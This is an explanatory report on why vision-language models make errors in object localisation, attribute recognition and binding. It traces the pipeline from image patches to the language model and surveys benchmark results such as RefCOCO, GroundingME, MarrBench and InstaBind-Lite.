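# Object localisation, attribute recognition and scene understanding as sources of error in vision-language models

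## What must a vision-language model do before it can reason about an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. The models behind Claude and ChatGPT are VLMs, and people ask them questions about photographs, charts, forms and screenshots. A wrong answer may come from poor reasoning, or the model may have picked out the wrong object or misread its colour, then reasoned correctly from that false premise. Current models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy, and Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers describes the company's models' object counts and locations as approximate.

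A vision-language model might be given a photograph of a kitchen dresser and asked, "How many of the red mugs on the top shelf are chipped?" A written description of the same shelf could list four mugs, where A is red and chipped, B is red and whole, C is blue and chipped, and D is red and chipped. Finding the answer, two, from this description takes only filtering and counting, because the description already separates the mugs, names each one and lists its properties. A photograph is a grid of colour values, so the model must first identify the mugs and their properties itself.

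Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, put the difference into a formula. Let I be the image and q the question. A function g extracts the objects from the image, each with its class (mug, bowl) and its attributes (red, chipped), and the answer is the number of extracted objects that match the question:

f(I, q) = |{o ∈ g(I) : o matches q}|

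In the worded version, somebody has already computed g. With a photograph, the model has to compute g itself, and most VLMs have no separate step for this. They go from pixels to answer in one pass through a network, so a mistake in g is visible only as a wrong number.

### From photograph to visual tokens

Software usually shrinks a large photograph before the model receives it, because larger images take more computation. Anthropic's models divide an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and the recent ones accept at most 4,784 patches. According to Anthropic, the software keeps the image's proportions and chooses the largest size at which neither side exceeds 2,576 pixels and the patch count stays within the limit. A photograph of 3840 × 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 × 1449. If a chip in the rim of a mug is 12 pixels across in the original, it shrinks to 8 pixels across and covers about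 8% of one patch. On the company's lower-resolution models, it would be under 5 pixels across.

OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide describes a similar procedure with 32-pixel patches and a choice of detail levels. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 × 6000 image, which needs 35,344 patches. At the "high" setting, GPT-5.6 uses 2,500, so the image shrinks to just over a quarter of its original width. Some open models have stricter limits. PaliGemma 2, as Alghisi and colleagues describe it, resizes every picture to 448 by 448 pixels. InternVL3 instead cuts a large picture into tiles, which keeps the detail but may split one mug between tiles whose tokens are far apart in the sequence.

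Next the image encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of roughly a thousand numbers. Its layers combine information across patches, so the vector for a patch of red glaze also reflects the handle beside it and the shelf below. Most developers start with an encoder from a contrastive image-text model such as CLIP or SigLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match but doesn't write text. The Qwen team at Alibaba, for example, built its open model on SigLIP-2, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Contrastive training rewards an encoder for capturing whatever helps match an image to its caption, and captions seldom mention details such as a chipped rim. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues more generally that such encoders keep high-level meaning but discard texture and fine spatial structure before any reasoning begins. The paper proposes a model without a separate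 encoder, so this criticism supports its own design.

Position can also be lost at this stage. An encoder of this kind handles a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies, so developers attach a position code that records the patch's row and column. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, left every pixel in place and reversed only the column numbers in that code. On left–right questions, three small open models then gave the same answer as for an actually mirrored image in 84% to 93% of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the code's influence, because with only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the model's answer counts as a success. Shifting the code by half the grid also flipped most answers.

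It is less clear what happens to position after that. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) traced it with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain some piece of information, here the row and column of each patch. In LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, the probes recovered position easily from the encoder's early layers but hardly at all from its last ones. Position became recoverable again inside the language model, peaking at layer 7 in InternVL and at layer 12 or 13 in LLaVA. They concluded that the language model rebuilds the layout from the order of the tokens and from traces at the image's corners. Consistent with this, shuffling the visual tokens reduced InternVL's score for drawing boxes around objects from 73% to 5% but barely changed its score for naming them.

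Yet Cui and colleagues found that reordering the visual tokens changed left–right answers no more than a control did. Differences in the models and tasks may be enough to explain the discrepancy. A successful probe shows that information is present, but does not show that the model uses it. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot pick up. For example, the encoder's output might still represent an object as "left of the plate" after it has stopped representing it as in "column 9".

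After the encoder comes a small network, the connector, which converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, the vectors that the language model reads alongside words. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole machine as a chain of functions:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the image, ψ is the encoder, σ is the question, and φ turns the question's words into vectors. CONN is the connector, FLAT puts everything in one sequence, and LM is the language model. The language model therefore gets information from the image only through CONN(ψ(x)).

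The connector between the vision encoder and the language model often compresses the image's features. In Qwen's models it merges each square of four patch vectors into one token, so a single token can cover parts of two mugs. Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after the connector. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of these neighbours, while Qwen2.5-VL kept about a tenth. However, Qwen2.5-VL's vectors were better at finding pictures of the same bird species after the connector, so a change in neighbours does not necessarily mean that information was lost.

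A second test by Li and colleagues is more relevant to the mugs. They trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the visual tokens and recorded where it did so poorly. In LLaVA and Idefics2, poor reconstruction of the patches that held the answer was associated with wrong answers, but they found no such link in Qwen2.5-VL. They acknowledge that the reconstructing network may be partly at fault. Qwen3-VL gives low-level detail a second route into the language model by feeding features from three depths of the encoder into the language model's first three layers.

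The language model now has the visual tokens and the words of the question in one sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time. Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* describes a study that blocked the flow of information at different layers. The results suggest that early layers copy image information into the question's tokens, and that later layers form the answer from the combined information.

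The model has to work out which features belong to which mug, because the sequence doesn't list the mugs as separate objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) calls this ability binding and finds that it is weaker when objects crowd together or share features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) offers a mechanism. In a search task with coloured letters, objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar vectors, and the model's attention to one interfered with its attention to another. Mugs on a shelf may interfere with one another in the same way, since they share a shape.

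Some VLMs drop the encoder and feed image patches almost directly to the language model, whose early layers then do the visual processing. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) lists Gemma4-12B among them. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched pairs of models with and without encoders. The encoder-free models lagged at every scale tested. By extrapolation, they should catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. They should need considerably more training to catch up on captions, screenshots and printed text, where visual detail matters most.

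### Three abilities and six judgements

The visual work that the mug question demands falls under three headings. Localisation is finding which region of the image holds the object in question. Attribute recognition is reading an object's properties, such as its colour, material, shape or state. Scene understanding is grasping how objects are arranged and related, and what kind of place or event the image shows. Spelled out, the question needs at least these judgements:

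1. which shelf is the top one, and which objects stand on it rather than hang in front of it (scene understanding);
2. which of those objects are mugs and which are bowls or jars (localisation);
3. where one mug ends and the next begins, if they overlap (localisation again);
4. what colour each mug is (attribute recognition);
5. whether each mug has a chip, as opposed to a painted mark or a glint of light (attribute recognition);
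6. whether the red and the chip are on the same mug (attribute binding, which means assigning each attribute to the object that has it).

The model can count only after it has done this. The blue mugs on the top shelf and the red ones lower down are what researchers call same-category distractors, objects of the same kind as the target that the model can confuse with it. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of wrong answer that ordinary accuracy scores the same: those that match a neighbouring object of the same kind and those that match nothing nearby. If a model wrongly calls mug B blue and the mug beside it is blue, it has probably read a colour correctly and given it to the wrong mug. If no mug on the shelf is blue, the error has another cause.

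### How small errors compound

If a model gets each of the six judgements right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The model therefore starts counting with at least one error about one time in four. At 99% per judgement, the chance that all six are right is 94%, and at 90% it is 53%. These figures are generous because they treat colour as a single judgement. Eight mugs have eight colours and eight rims, and at 95% each, the chance of judging all sixteen correctly is only 44%.

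Treating errors as independent is an approximation. Glare or heavy downscaling spoils many judgements about the same photograph, so errors tend to cluster. If a model makes six judgements about each photograph, each with 95% accuracy, the chance that all six are right could be from 70%, if no two errors ever fall on the same photograph, to 95%, if they always occur together.

The judgements are also linked inside the model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues switched off the attention heads (the units through which one token draws information from others) that mattered most for naming an object. The model also became much worse at locating objects, although mostly different heads handle that task. They interpret this to mean that the model identifies an object first and then works out its extent. If so, a model that fails to recognise a mug will also fail to locate it.

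Not every error changes the answer. If a model is asked to count the chipped red mugs in an image, misreading the colour of an unchipped mug has no effect on the count. If the model overlooks one chipped red mug and wrongly includes a chipped orange one, the two errors cancel out and the count is still right. This is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that check only the final count.

### Matching without counting: an early case

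In *Seeing past words*, Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues (2020) showed early on that models can be much better at recognising what is in a picture than at counting it. They tested three forerunners of today's VLMs, which took their image regions from a separate object detector. One task was to judge whether a sentence belonged to a picture. ViLBERT, trained on image-caption pairs, was right about 97% of the time. The wrong sentences were captions drawn at random from thousands of other pictures, so recognising a single object, such as a zebra, would often have been enough to answer correctly.

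The other task used statements about number, such as "There are 4 magnets on the bottom of the fridge". Without further training, ViLBERT scored about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It accepted roughly three quarters of both the true and the false statements. Training on counting examples raised its score to between 71% and 74% on the ordinary test. But when Parcalabescu and colleagues trained the models only on pictures whose answer was an even number and tested them on odd ones, the models ranked the right number above a wrong one less than a fifth of the time. They contrast this with earlier work in which text-only language models performed well on numbers absent from their training data. They concluded that the models exploited regularities in the data and failed to tell individual objects apart.

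Parcalabescu and colleagues blanked out the number in each statement and had another of the models, LXMERT, fill it in. On a test set that mixed rare and common numbers more evenly, 51% of its wrong answers were "two". This is a language prior, an expectation learned from training data that can determine an answer without the image. Small numbers are common in such data, so "two" is a reasonable guess when the image gives no clear evidence. Trott describes a newer case in which researchers changed the number of rows on a chessboard and VLMs often still answered eight. Priors are generally useful, since most chessboards do have eight rows, but they make errors hard to spot because an answer based on expectation reads the same as one based on the image.

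Many VLMs now write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the final answer, and the Qwen team trained "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL on long examples of it. For the dresser, it might read, "There are four mugs on the top shelf, three of them are red, and two of those are chipped, so the answer is two." Everything before "so" describes the photograph, and if any of it is false, the answer can be wrong even when the reasoning is valid. The model can attend to its visual tokens again while it writes, but in the ordinary design the encoder has already finished, so more writing cannot restore a chip that was lost when the software shrank the image. Writing can still help with objects that remain visible in the smaller image. Trott's example is Molmo, an open model that its developers trained to point at things and that counts items by marking them one after another.

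## Can models say where an object is?

Counting chipped mugs tests localisation only indirectly, because errors can cancel out. For a direct test, researchers use referring expressions, which are phrases that pick out one object among others, such as "the mug left of the kettle". The model receives an image and a phrase and must give the object's location in the image.

### Boxes, points and numbered marks

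Models usually reply with a box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the object, written as ordinary text. In the reply [412, 300, 512, 400], the numbers are the box's left, top, right and bottom edges. Models have learned different conventions for these numbers. Qwen2.5-VL counts in pixels, while other models use a fixed scale whatever the size of the image (Dong, Yang and colleagues, *Ref-Adv*, 2026). *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 gave more accurate boxes when asked for the vertical coordinate first. A low score can therefore come from a mismatch of conventions as well as from poor vision.

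For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, Li and colleagues found no convention that produced usable boxes, so they left these models out of their main results. The models may still have found the objects. In *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics*, Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on photographs of the kind that smart glasses take. GPT-5 was far worse than the open Qwen2.5-VL models at drawing a box around the object that a question was about. Yet the proprietary models were the best at naming that object, and GPT-5 named it correctly about 60% of the time. To name the right car in a street full of cars, a model must in some sense have found it. Oh and colleagues think Qwen probably drew better boxes because its developers explicitly trained it to do so.

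Some models reply with a point instead of a box. A point is easier to produce but doesn't show where the object ends. *Point-It-Out* (2025) tests both formats on 501 questions about homes, kitchens, roads and robot arms, and converts the replies to a common measure of overlap. On this test, models trained on locations, such as Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL, did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model did worse on parts of objects, such as "the handle of the left cup", than on whole objects, and even Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL scored below 0.5 out of 1 on parts.

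In the third format, a separate program outlines and numbers the objects in the image, and the model answers by choosing a number. This lets researchers test models that are poor at giving coordinates. However, if the program misses the right object, the model has no correct number to choose.

### Scoring a box

Researchers compare the model's box with one that a person drew or checked. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

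IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose the image is a grid of 1000 by 1000 units and the correct box around a mug is a square with sides of 100 units. The model draws a square of the right size but places it 20 units too far right and 20 too far down. The two squares share an area of 80 × 80 = 6,400. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600, so the IoU is 6,400 / 13,600, or 0.47. Most tests count a box as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one fails even though it covers nearly two thirds of the correct box.

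The same slip matters more for a small object than for a big one. A shift of 20 units both horizontally and vertically leaves an IoU of 0.82 if the correct box has sides of 400 units, but only 0.06 if it has sides of 30 units. This probably helps explain why Oh and colleagues found that accuracy correlated much more strongly with the size of the object (0.42) than with how crowded the scene was (−0.12).

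Accuracy at a threshold also counts both a box around the wrong mug and a loose box around the right mug as wrong. Comparing several thresholds helps separate these failures, because a model that picks the right object but draws the box inaccurately gains a lot when the threshold drops. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) asked models to box the part of an image that contradicted its caption. GPT-5 was right 34.1% of the time at a threshold of 0.3, 17.4% at 0.5 and 6.5% at 0.7. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 30.8%, 22.8% and 16.4%, so GPT-5 was ahead at the loosest threshold and behind at the other two.

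### Why RefCOCO no longer separates models

The standard tests of localisation are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which date from 2014 to 2016 and pair everyday photographs with short phrases that people wrote. Models now score so high that the tests barely distinguish them. In *GroundingPI* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max scores 95.1% on RefCOCO and GPT-6 Astra scores 93.6%. Qwen3-VL-4B, a far smaller and older model, reaches 92.1%.

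One reason is that the phrases are easy. They average 3.6 words in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ and 8.4 in RefCOCOg. Dong and colleagues tested how much of each phrase a model needs. When they replaced every phrase with "the one", which contains no information about the target, Qwen2.5-VL-72B still boxed the intended object in 35% of RefCOCO items and 39% of RefCOCO+ items. Dong and colleagues suspect that the model learned regularities from training data that came from the same source as the test. When they kept the real words but shuffled them, the model's score on RefCOCO fell only from 92.7% to 82.8%, so it could usually find the object without word order to show which word modified which.

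*BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found labelling errors in up to 24% of items in the RefCOCO family of benchmarks. With so many errors, a gap of one or two points between top-scoring models is weak evidence that one localises better than the other.

### Telling a mug from the mug beside it

Dong and colleagues built Ref-Adv to test whether models can distinguish an object from others of the same category. It has 5,000 phrases, each describing a target in a photograph that contains at least three objects of the target's kind. At least one of the others is a "hard distractor", their term for an object that matches part of the phrase. For "the red mug with a chipped rim", a hard distractor could be a red mug with an intact rim. GPT-4o proposed most of the phrases, using as few details as it could, and people wrote the rest. Three annotators then checked each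 item, and only 18.7% of the machine-written phrases passed.

Ref-Adv and RefCOCO both average 4.0 distractors per image, but Ref-Adv's distractors resemble the target, and its phrases describe how the target differs from them. About a fifth of the phrases include a negation, such as "the mug without a handle". When the phrase was only "the one", Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 21%, about what a random choice among five objects would give.

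With the real phrases, the same model scored 58.3%, compared with 92.7% on RefCOCO. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.7%, but it chose among numbered marks instead of drawing a box. Models often chose the hard distractor, which suggests that they found the right kind of object but didn't check every detail.

One of the checks on Ref-Adv is less convincing. If each phrase contains only the details it needs, removing one should often leave the model unable to tell the target from the hard distractors. Removing one detail lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv, not much more than the 4.7-point drop on RefCOCO. Many of the phrases probably still contain more details than they need.

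Newer models do better. On a public subset of 1,142 items, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 68.0%, while the best Qwen2.5-VL model scored 54.0%. Size made almost no difference within the Qwen3.5 family, where a model with 27 billion parameters scored 67.3%. The largest model still did worse on crowded images, scoring 70.1% on those with two or three distractors and 56.6% on those with seven or more. Its overall score also fell to 34.2% when a box needed an IoU of 0.9 to count as correct.

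Models sometimes fail because the question is ambiguous. When someone photographs a street and asks about "this car", the model may have no way to tell which car they mean. Oh and colleagues rewrote such questions to identify the object, for example as "the grey car on the right", and accuracy on them rose by an average of 44%. The Qwen models improved most. Llama 3.2 and GPT-5-mini did not improve, so ambiguity was not their main problem.

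### Four kinds of difficulty

Li and colleagues published GroundingME in December 2025. It has 1,005 items, and its images are much larger and more crowded than RefCOCO's. The typical target covers 1% of the image and has at least six others of its kind around it, and the typical description is 40 words long. The items fall into four groups:

- **Discriminative** (204 items): the target differs from similar objects in its appearance, a component, its state or some text on it, such as a boat with "1-1-03" on its hull.
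- **Spatial** (300 items): the description gives the target's position relative to other things or its place in a sequence, such as a flag with five more flags to its right.
- **Limited** (300 items): something partly hides the target, or it is tiny.
- **Rejection** (201 items): the description contains a false detail, so nothing in the image matches it, and the correct reply is "null".

The team tested 25 models from 2025. The best, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 45.1%. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Vision scored 42.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20.7%, and most of the others scored between 10% and 40%. On rejection items, 16 of the 25 models scored 0%, and the highest score was 7%. These items make up a fifth of the test, so a model that never rejects cannot score above 80%. Qwen3-VL-235B answered about 56% of the other items correctly, so failure to reject explains only part of its low total.

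Larger models generally did better. Between the 2-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the overall score rose from 21.1% to 39.5%. The rise was steepest for descriptions of relative position, from 11.3% to 61.3%. The rejection score stayed at zero at every size. On tiny objects, the 32-billion version did worse than the 4-billion version, scoring 7.3% against 48.7%. Li and colleagues report this as an anomaly and don't explain it. Cropping tools, which ought to help with tiny objects, brought Claude Sonnet 4.5 only to 7.3% on them, partly because its boxes were slightly off.

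Thinking, in which a model writes a chain of thought before it replies, had a more mixed effect. All seven models that the team tested with and without thinking improved overall with it, by 1.9 to 7.4 points. The table shows where the gains came from in one model and the results of a training experiment on a smaller one. All figures are percentages of correct replies.

| GroundingME items | Qwen3-VL-235B | The same, with thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B | The same, after training on false descriptions |
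|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 69.6 | 65.2 | 61.3 | 40.2 |
| Spatial | 49.7 | 73.7 | 26.3 | 24.0 |
| Limited | 54.0 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 17.0 |
| Rejection | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| All items | 45.1 | 49.8 | 31.0 | 26.0 |

Thinking raised scores by 24 points on spatial items, where the model has to work through a description step by step, but lowered them by 9 points on hidden and tiny objects, which are mostly hard to see. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL is a separately trained model, so these differences may partly reflect its training. Still, they fit the idea that writing out its reasoning helps a model use the visual information it already has but doesn't help it pick up more.

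### When nothing matches the description

When a model never rejects a description, any reasoning that follows may go wrong. If someone asks whether the green mug on the dresser is chipped, and no mug there is green, the model will pick some mug and say whether that one is chipped. People handle such cases well. Li and colleagues showed human annotators 100 GroundingME items, about half of which had false descriptions, and the annotators correctly judged whether a match existed in 91 of them. This yes-or-no judgement is easier than drawing a box, but the models failed at it too.

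Two of the team's published chains of thought suggest that a model can fail to reject a description even when it has detected a mismatch. The description was of a light-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the child in the image had light hair, a white shirt and blue shorts. In one attempt, Qwen3-VL-235B identified the mismatch and replied "null". In another, it identified that the sleeves and trousers didn't match, suggested that the description might contain an error, and boxed the child anyway. That guess might be sensible with a human questioner, but the model had been instructed to reply "null" unless every detail was accurate.

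In a further experiment that supports this, the team had the model answer each item 16 times and asked a second model to pick the best attempt by comparing the chains of thought. When the second model was DeepSeek-R1, which reads only text, the rejection score rose from 5.7% to 15.4%. In the additional rejections, the first model had described the mismatch correctly in at least one attempt.

Li and colleagues suspected that models rarely reject descriptions that match nothing in the image because their training data contains few such descriptions. They altered RefCOCOg descriptions so that nothing matched, mixed them with ordinary ones in various proportions, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 30,000 examples. When two thirds of the examples had altered descriptions, rejection on held-out RefCOCOg items rose from 30.5% to 97.3%. On GroundingME it rose from 0% to 27.9%, but the model did so much worse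 on the rest of the benchmark that its overall score fell.

Training on ordinary RefCOCOg items, which are much easier than GroundingME's, may have caused that loss. The false descriptions are probably not the main cause. Accuracy on the items that do have a match had already dropped from 38.8% to about 33% when false descriptions made up only a ninth of the training data and ordinary RefCOCOg items made up most of the rest.

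In *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension*, the Spirit AI Agent Team (2026) found a similar trade-off in a newer model. On a version of RefCOCO that includes phrases without a match, Qwen3.5-9B correctly returned nothing for 27% of those phrases and scored 90% on phrases that matched one object. Training on the dataset raised the first figure to 89% but lowered the second to 74%. On images from robotics, the same kind of training raised the first figure from 63% to 96% and the second from 79% to 92%, so learning to reject doesn't have to make a model worse at finding objects. The team also left the VLM unchanged and trained an attached object detector to draw the boxes with the VLM's help. On the RefCOCO variant, this combination scored 86% on phrases without a match and 84% on phrases that matched one object.

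### Late-2026 models and exact outlines

Proprietary models used to be weak at drawing boxes, but this weakness has largely gone. In November 2026, Hodan and colleagues tested 17 models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude, Qwen and Gemma families with phrases such as "the biggest mug" and "all mugs on the table". They measured average precision, which penalises both missed objects and extra boxes, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 72.6%, and they conclude that the strongest models locate most objects well in the flat image. For three-dimensional boxes, Gemini 4 Carbon scored only 12.4%, even with looser thresholds. Its boxes usually lay in the right direction from the camera, but their distance was often wrong by more than the size of the object.

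A box around a mug only roughly describes the mug's shape, because it also includes the gap inside the handle. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reproduce exact shapes. It has 54 classic computer-vision tasks in eight families. Some involve outlining objects, parts of objects or cells under a microscope. Others go beyond localisation and include tracking motion, separating shadows from surfaces and restoring damaged images.

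Models that can write code could cheat on such tasks by running an edge detector or a segmentation program on the image, and the score would then measure the program. Tang and colleagues prevent this by denying the model's code access to the image. The model may look at the image and ask for enlarged crops, changes in contrast or a grid with labelled coordinates. It must then write a program that draws the answer. The testers run this program in an environment that contains no images and compare the drawing with a hidden answer. To outline a mug, the model has to read off positions along the rim and the handle by eye and put them into the program as numbers. It can lay its drawing over the image and correct it before submitting.

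Each task has two to five checks, for a total of 242. The 21 coarse checks test roughly whether the model recognised what was there, and the 118 pixel-level checks test whether it drew the shapes in the right place. Pixel-level checks account for 70% of the score on average.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. Qwen3.8-Max scored 37.8, and the other six models scored between 12.1 and 28.9. All ten did better on coarse checks than on pixel-level checks within the same tasks. The gap ranged from 14.0 points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 36.4 for GLM-5.3-Flash. In one task, the top three models traced all 11 glands in a microscope image, while Qwen3.8-Max drew 12 straight strips in roughly the right area and scored 3.5.

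The results were much worse on real images. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 73.8 on the 40 tasks with computer-generated images and 40.8 on the 14 with real ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 72.4 to 25.4. The two sets contain different tasks, so the drop may not be due to the images alone. Specialised programs with access to the pixels still scored far higher than the VLMs on some tasks. One built to trace blood vessels in the retina scored 97.5, while the best VLM scored 18.8. The gap was only about three points on estimating motion between frames.

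The scores are rough. Forty-nine of the 54 tasks have a single test input, and each model attempted each task once, so a rerun could give noticeably different results. The margins of error reflect the choice of tasks but not this run-to-run variation, and the top three models' ranges already overlap heavily. Tang and colleagues also settled the final weights after the main runs, which lowered every model's score by 1.8 to 6.0 points but left the ranking unchanged. Some of the low scores have little to do with vision. DeepSeek V4 Flash, in last place, submitted an answer in only about a quarter of the tasks, and the testers scored the last program it had written in the others.

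The gap between coarse and pixel-level scores is also hard to interpret. A simple image-processing program showed no such gap, so the gap isn't built into the scoring. But the model has to detect an outline, retain its coordinates over dozens of steps and turn them into working code, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show which of these stages loses the detail.

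## Why do models give an object the wrong colour, material or state?

A model that can find the right object may still get its colour wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a red, a white, a blue and a green mug on a shelf, in that order, and someone asks for the colour of the third. The model might find the third mug but answer "black", because dark blue glaze looks black in a dim photograph. It might pick the fourth mug by mistake and correctly identify it as green. Or it might find the third mug and detect all four colours, but assign green to the third mug and blue to the fourth.

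The last two mistakes both produce the answer "green", so researchers change the image to tell them apart. If the photograph shows only one mug, the model can misread its colour but can't confuse it with another mug. If the photograph shows all four mugs with a box drawn around the third, the model doesn't have to find the right mug, but it can still give that mug the colour of another.

### Reading a single object

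Models easily recognise an object's colour when it is the only object in the image. Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025), in *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*, generated images of 67 kinds of everyday object, each alone on a white background. The objects came in nine colours, including colours rare for those objects in real life. Contrastive image-text models had to pick the best match for each image from four phrases, such as "red cup" and "blue cup", and CLIP and SigLIP almost always chose correctly.

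Both models did much worse on size. When the phrases used "big", CLIP scored 30% and SigLIP 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. With "tiny", they scored 47% and 58%. However, "size" here meant how much of the picture the object filled, and people seldom call a cup big because the camera was close to it.

Photographs are harder. In *AVA-Bench*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested nine image encoders on 14 separate abilities, with about 218,000 questions. They attached each encoder to a small language model, left the encoder unchanged and trained the rest on one ability at a time. If a question would otherwise have required the model to find something, they usually drew a box around it. For colour, a program boxed a patch of nearly uniform colour, and the model had to give that colour as numbers.

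The supplement to *AVA-Bench* reports the average colour error on a scale where 1 is roughly the smallest difference that people notice. SAM, an encoder built for outlining objects, had the smallest error at 9.9, compared with 12.3 for SigLIP-2 and 19.9 for CLIP. People would notice errors of this size, but a slightly wrong shade of red is often still red. On other attributes, the encoders identified 81% to 94% of textures from close-ups, and the direction an object faced in 67% to 86% of cases. The best encoder identified the emotion on a boxed face, from seven options, only 61% of the time.

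Mai and colleagues also tested what the boxes contribute, using a task in which the model had to say where one object lay relative to another. When boxes marked both objects, the encoders did similarly well. Without the boxes, their scores varied more, and the ranking closely followed how well each encoder localised objects. An encoder can therefore score poorly on one ability because it lacks another. These results probably overstate the encoders' abilities, because each was paired with a language model trained on the same kind of question as the test, unlike in an ordinary VLM.

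### The binding problem

When a scene contains several objects, a visual system also has to track which features belong to which object. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must attend to objects one at a time whenever only a combination of features distinguishes them. For example, neither colour nor shape alone is enough to find a green T among green Ls and red Ts.

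People who lack the time for this sometimes combine features of different objects, an error called an illusory conjunction. When Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed people coloured shapes for a fifth of a second, some reported combinations that weren't there, such as a green triangle when the green shape had been a circle.

The number of possible mix-ups grows quickly with the number of objects. If a system detects only that a row of three mugs contains a red, a white and a blue one, it can assign the colours to the positions in 3! = 6 ways, only one of which is correct. For six mugs of different colours, there are 6! = 720 ways.

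Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to reuse features across objects, so "green T" and "green L" would share a representation of green. This would explain the interference between coloured letters in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. A system could avoid the problem by representing every combination separately, but ten colours, ten shapes and ten materials would then require 1,000 representations, while a system that reuses features needs only 30.

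*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) applied the binding problem to VLMs. It found that performance on scenes with several objects depends on how likely the objects' features are to interfere with one another, and that models count less accurately when the objects look alike.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that VLMs keep objects apart using a kind of internal label that depends on an object's position and not on what the object is. They traced binding errors, in which a model attaches a feature to the wrong object, to failures of this labelling. Information about which features belong to which object may survive such a failure, since *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that probes can extract it from image encoders. If models do label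 objects by position, we would expect them to confuse an object most often with its neighbours.

### Tracing a wrong colour to its source

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, tested this expectation on 524 photographs. Each contains a group of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or umbrellas, in a clear order and with distinguishable colours. For people, the colour is that of their upper clothing. The 9,580 questions have four levels:

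1. from position to colour: "What color is the leftmost car?"
2. from colour to position: "Where is the red car?"
3. through a neighbour: "What color is the car to the right of the red car?"
4. checking a statement: "Is the middle car red?"

A wrong answer counts as a misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the group. The misbinding rate is the share of all questions that receive such an answer. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is a percentage of misbindings.

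| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Matches nothing in the group | Misbindings from an adjacent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 78.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 77.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 7.9 | 78.7 |

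The weaker models differ from the stronger ones mainly by misbinding more often. LLaVA-1.5 misbound almost four times as often as Qwen3-VL-Plus, though both gave answers that matched nothing in the group about equally often.

About 81% of misbindings came from an adjacent object, but nearly three quarters of the groups have only three objects, so most objects are adjacent to most of the others. If each wrong colour came from a randomly chosen member of the group, about 60% would come from a neighbour. The third level also inflates the 81% figure, because a model that just repeats "red" from the question names a neighbour's colour. Neighbours probably cause more than their share of errors, but the excess is modest. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell whether physical distance matters, because they measured only the order of the objects.

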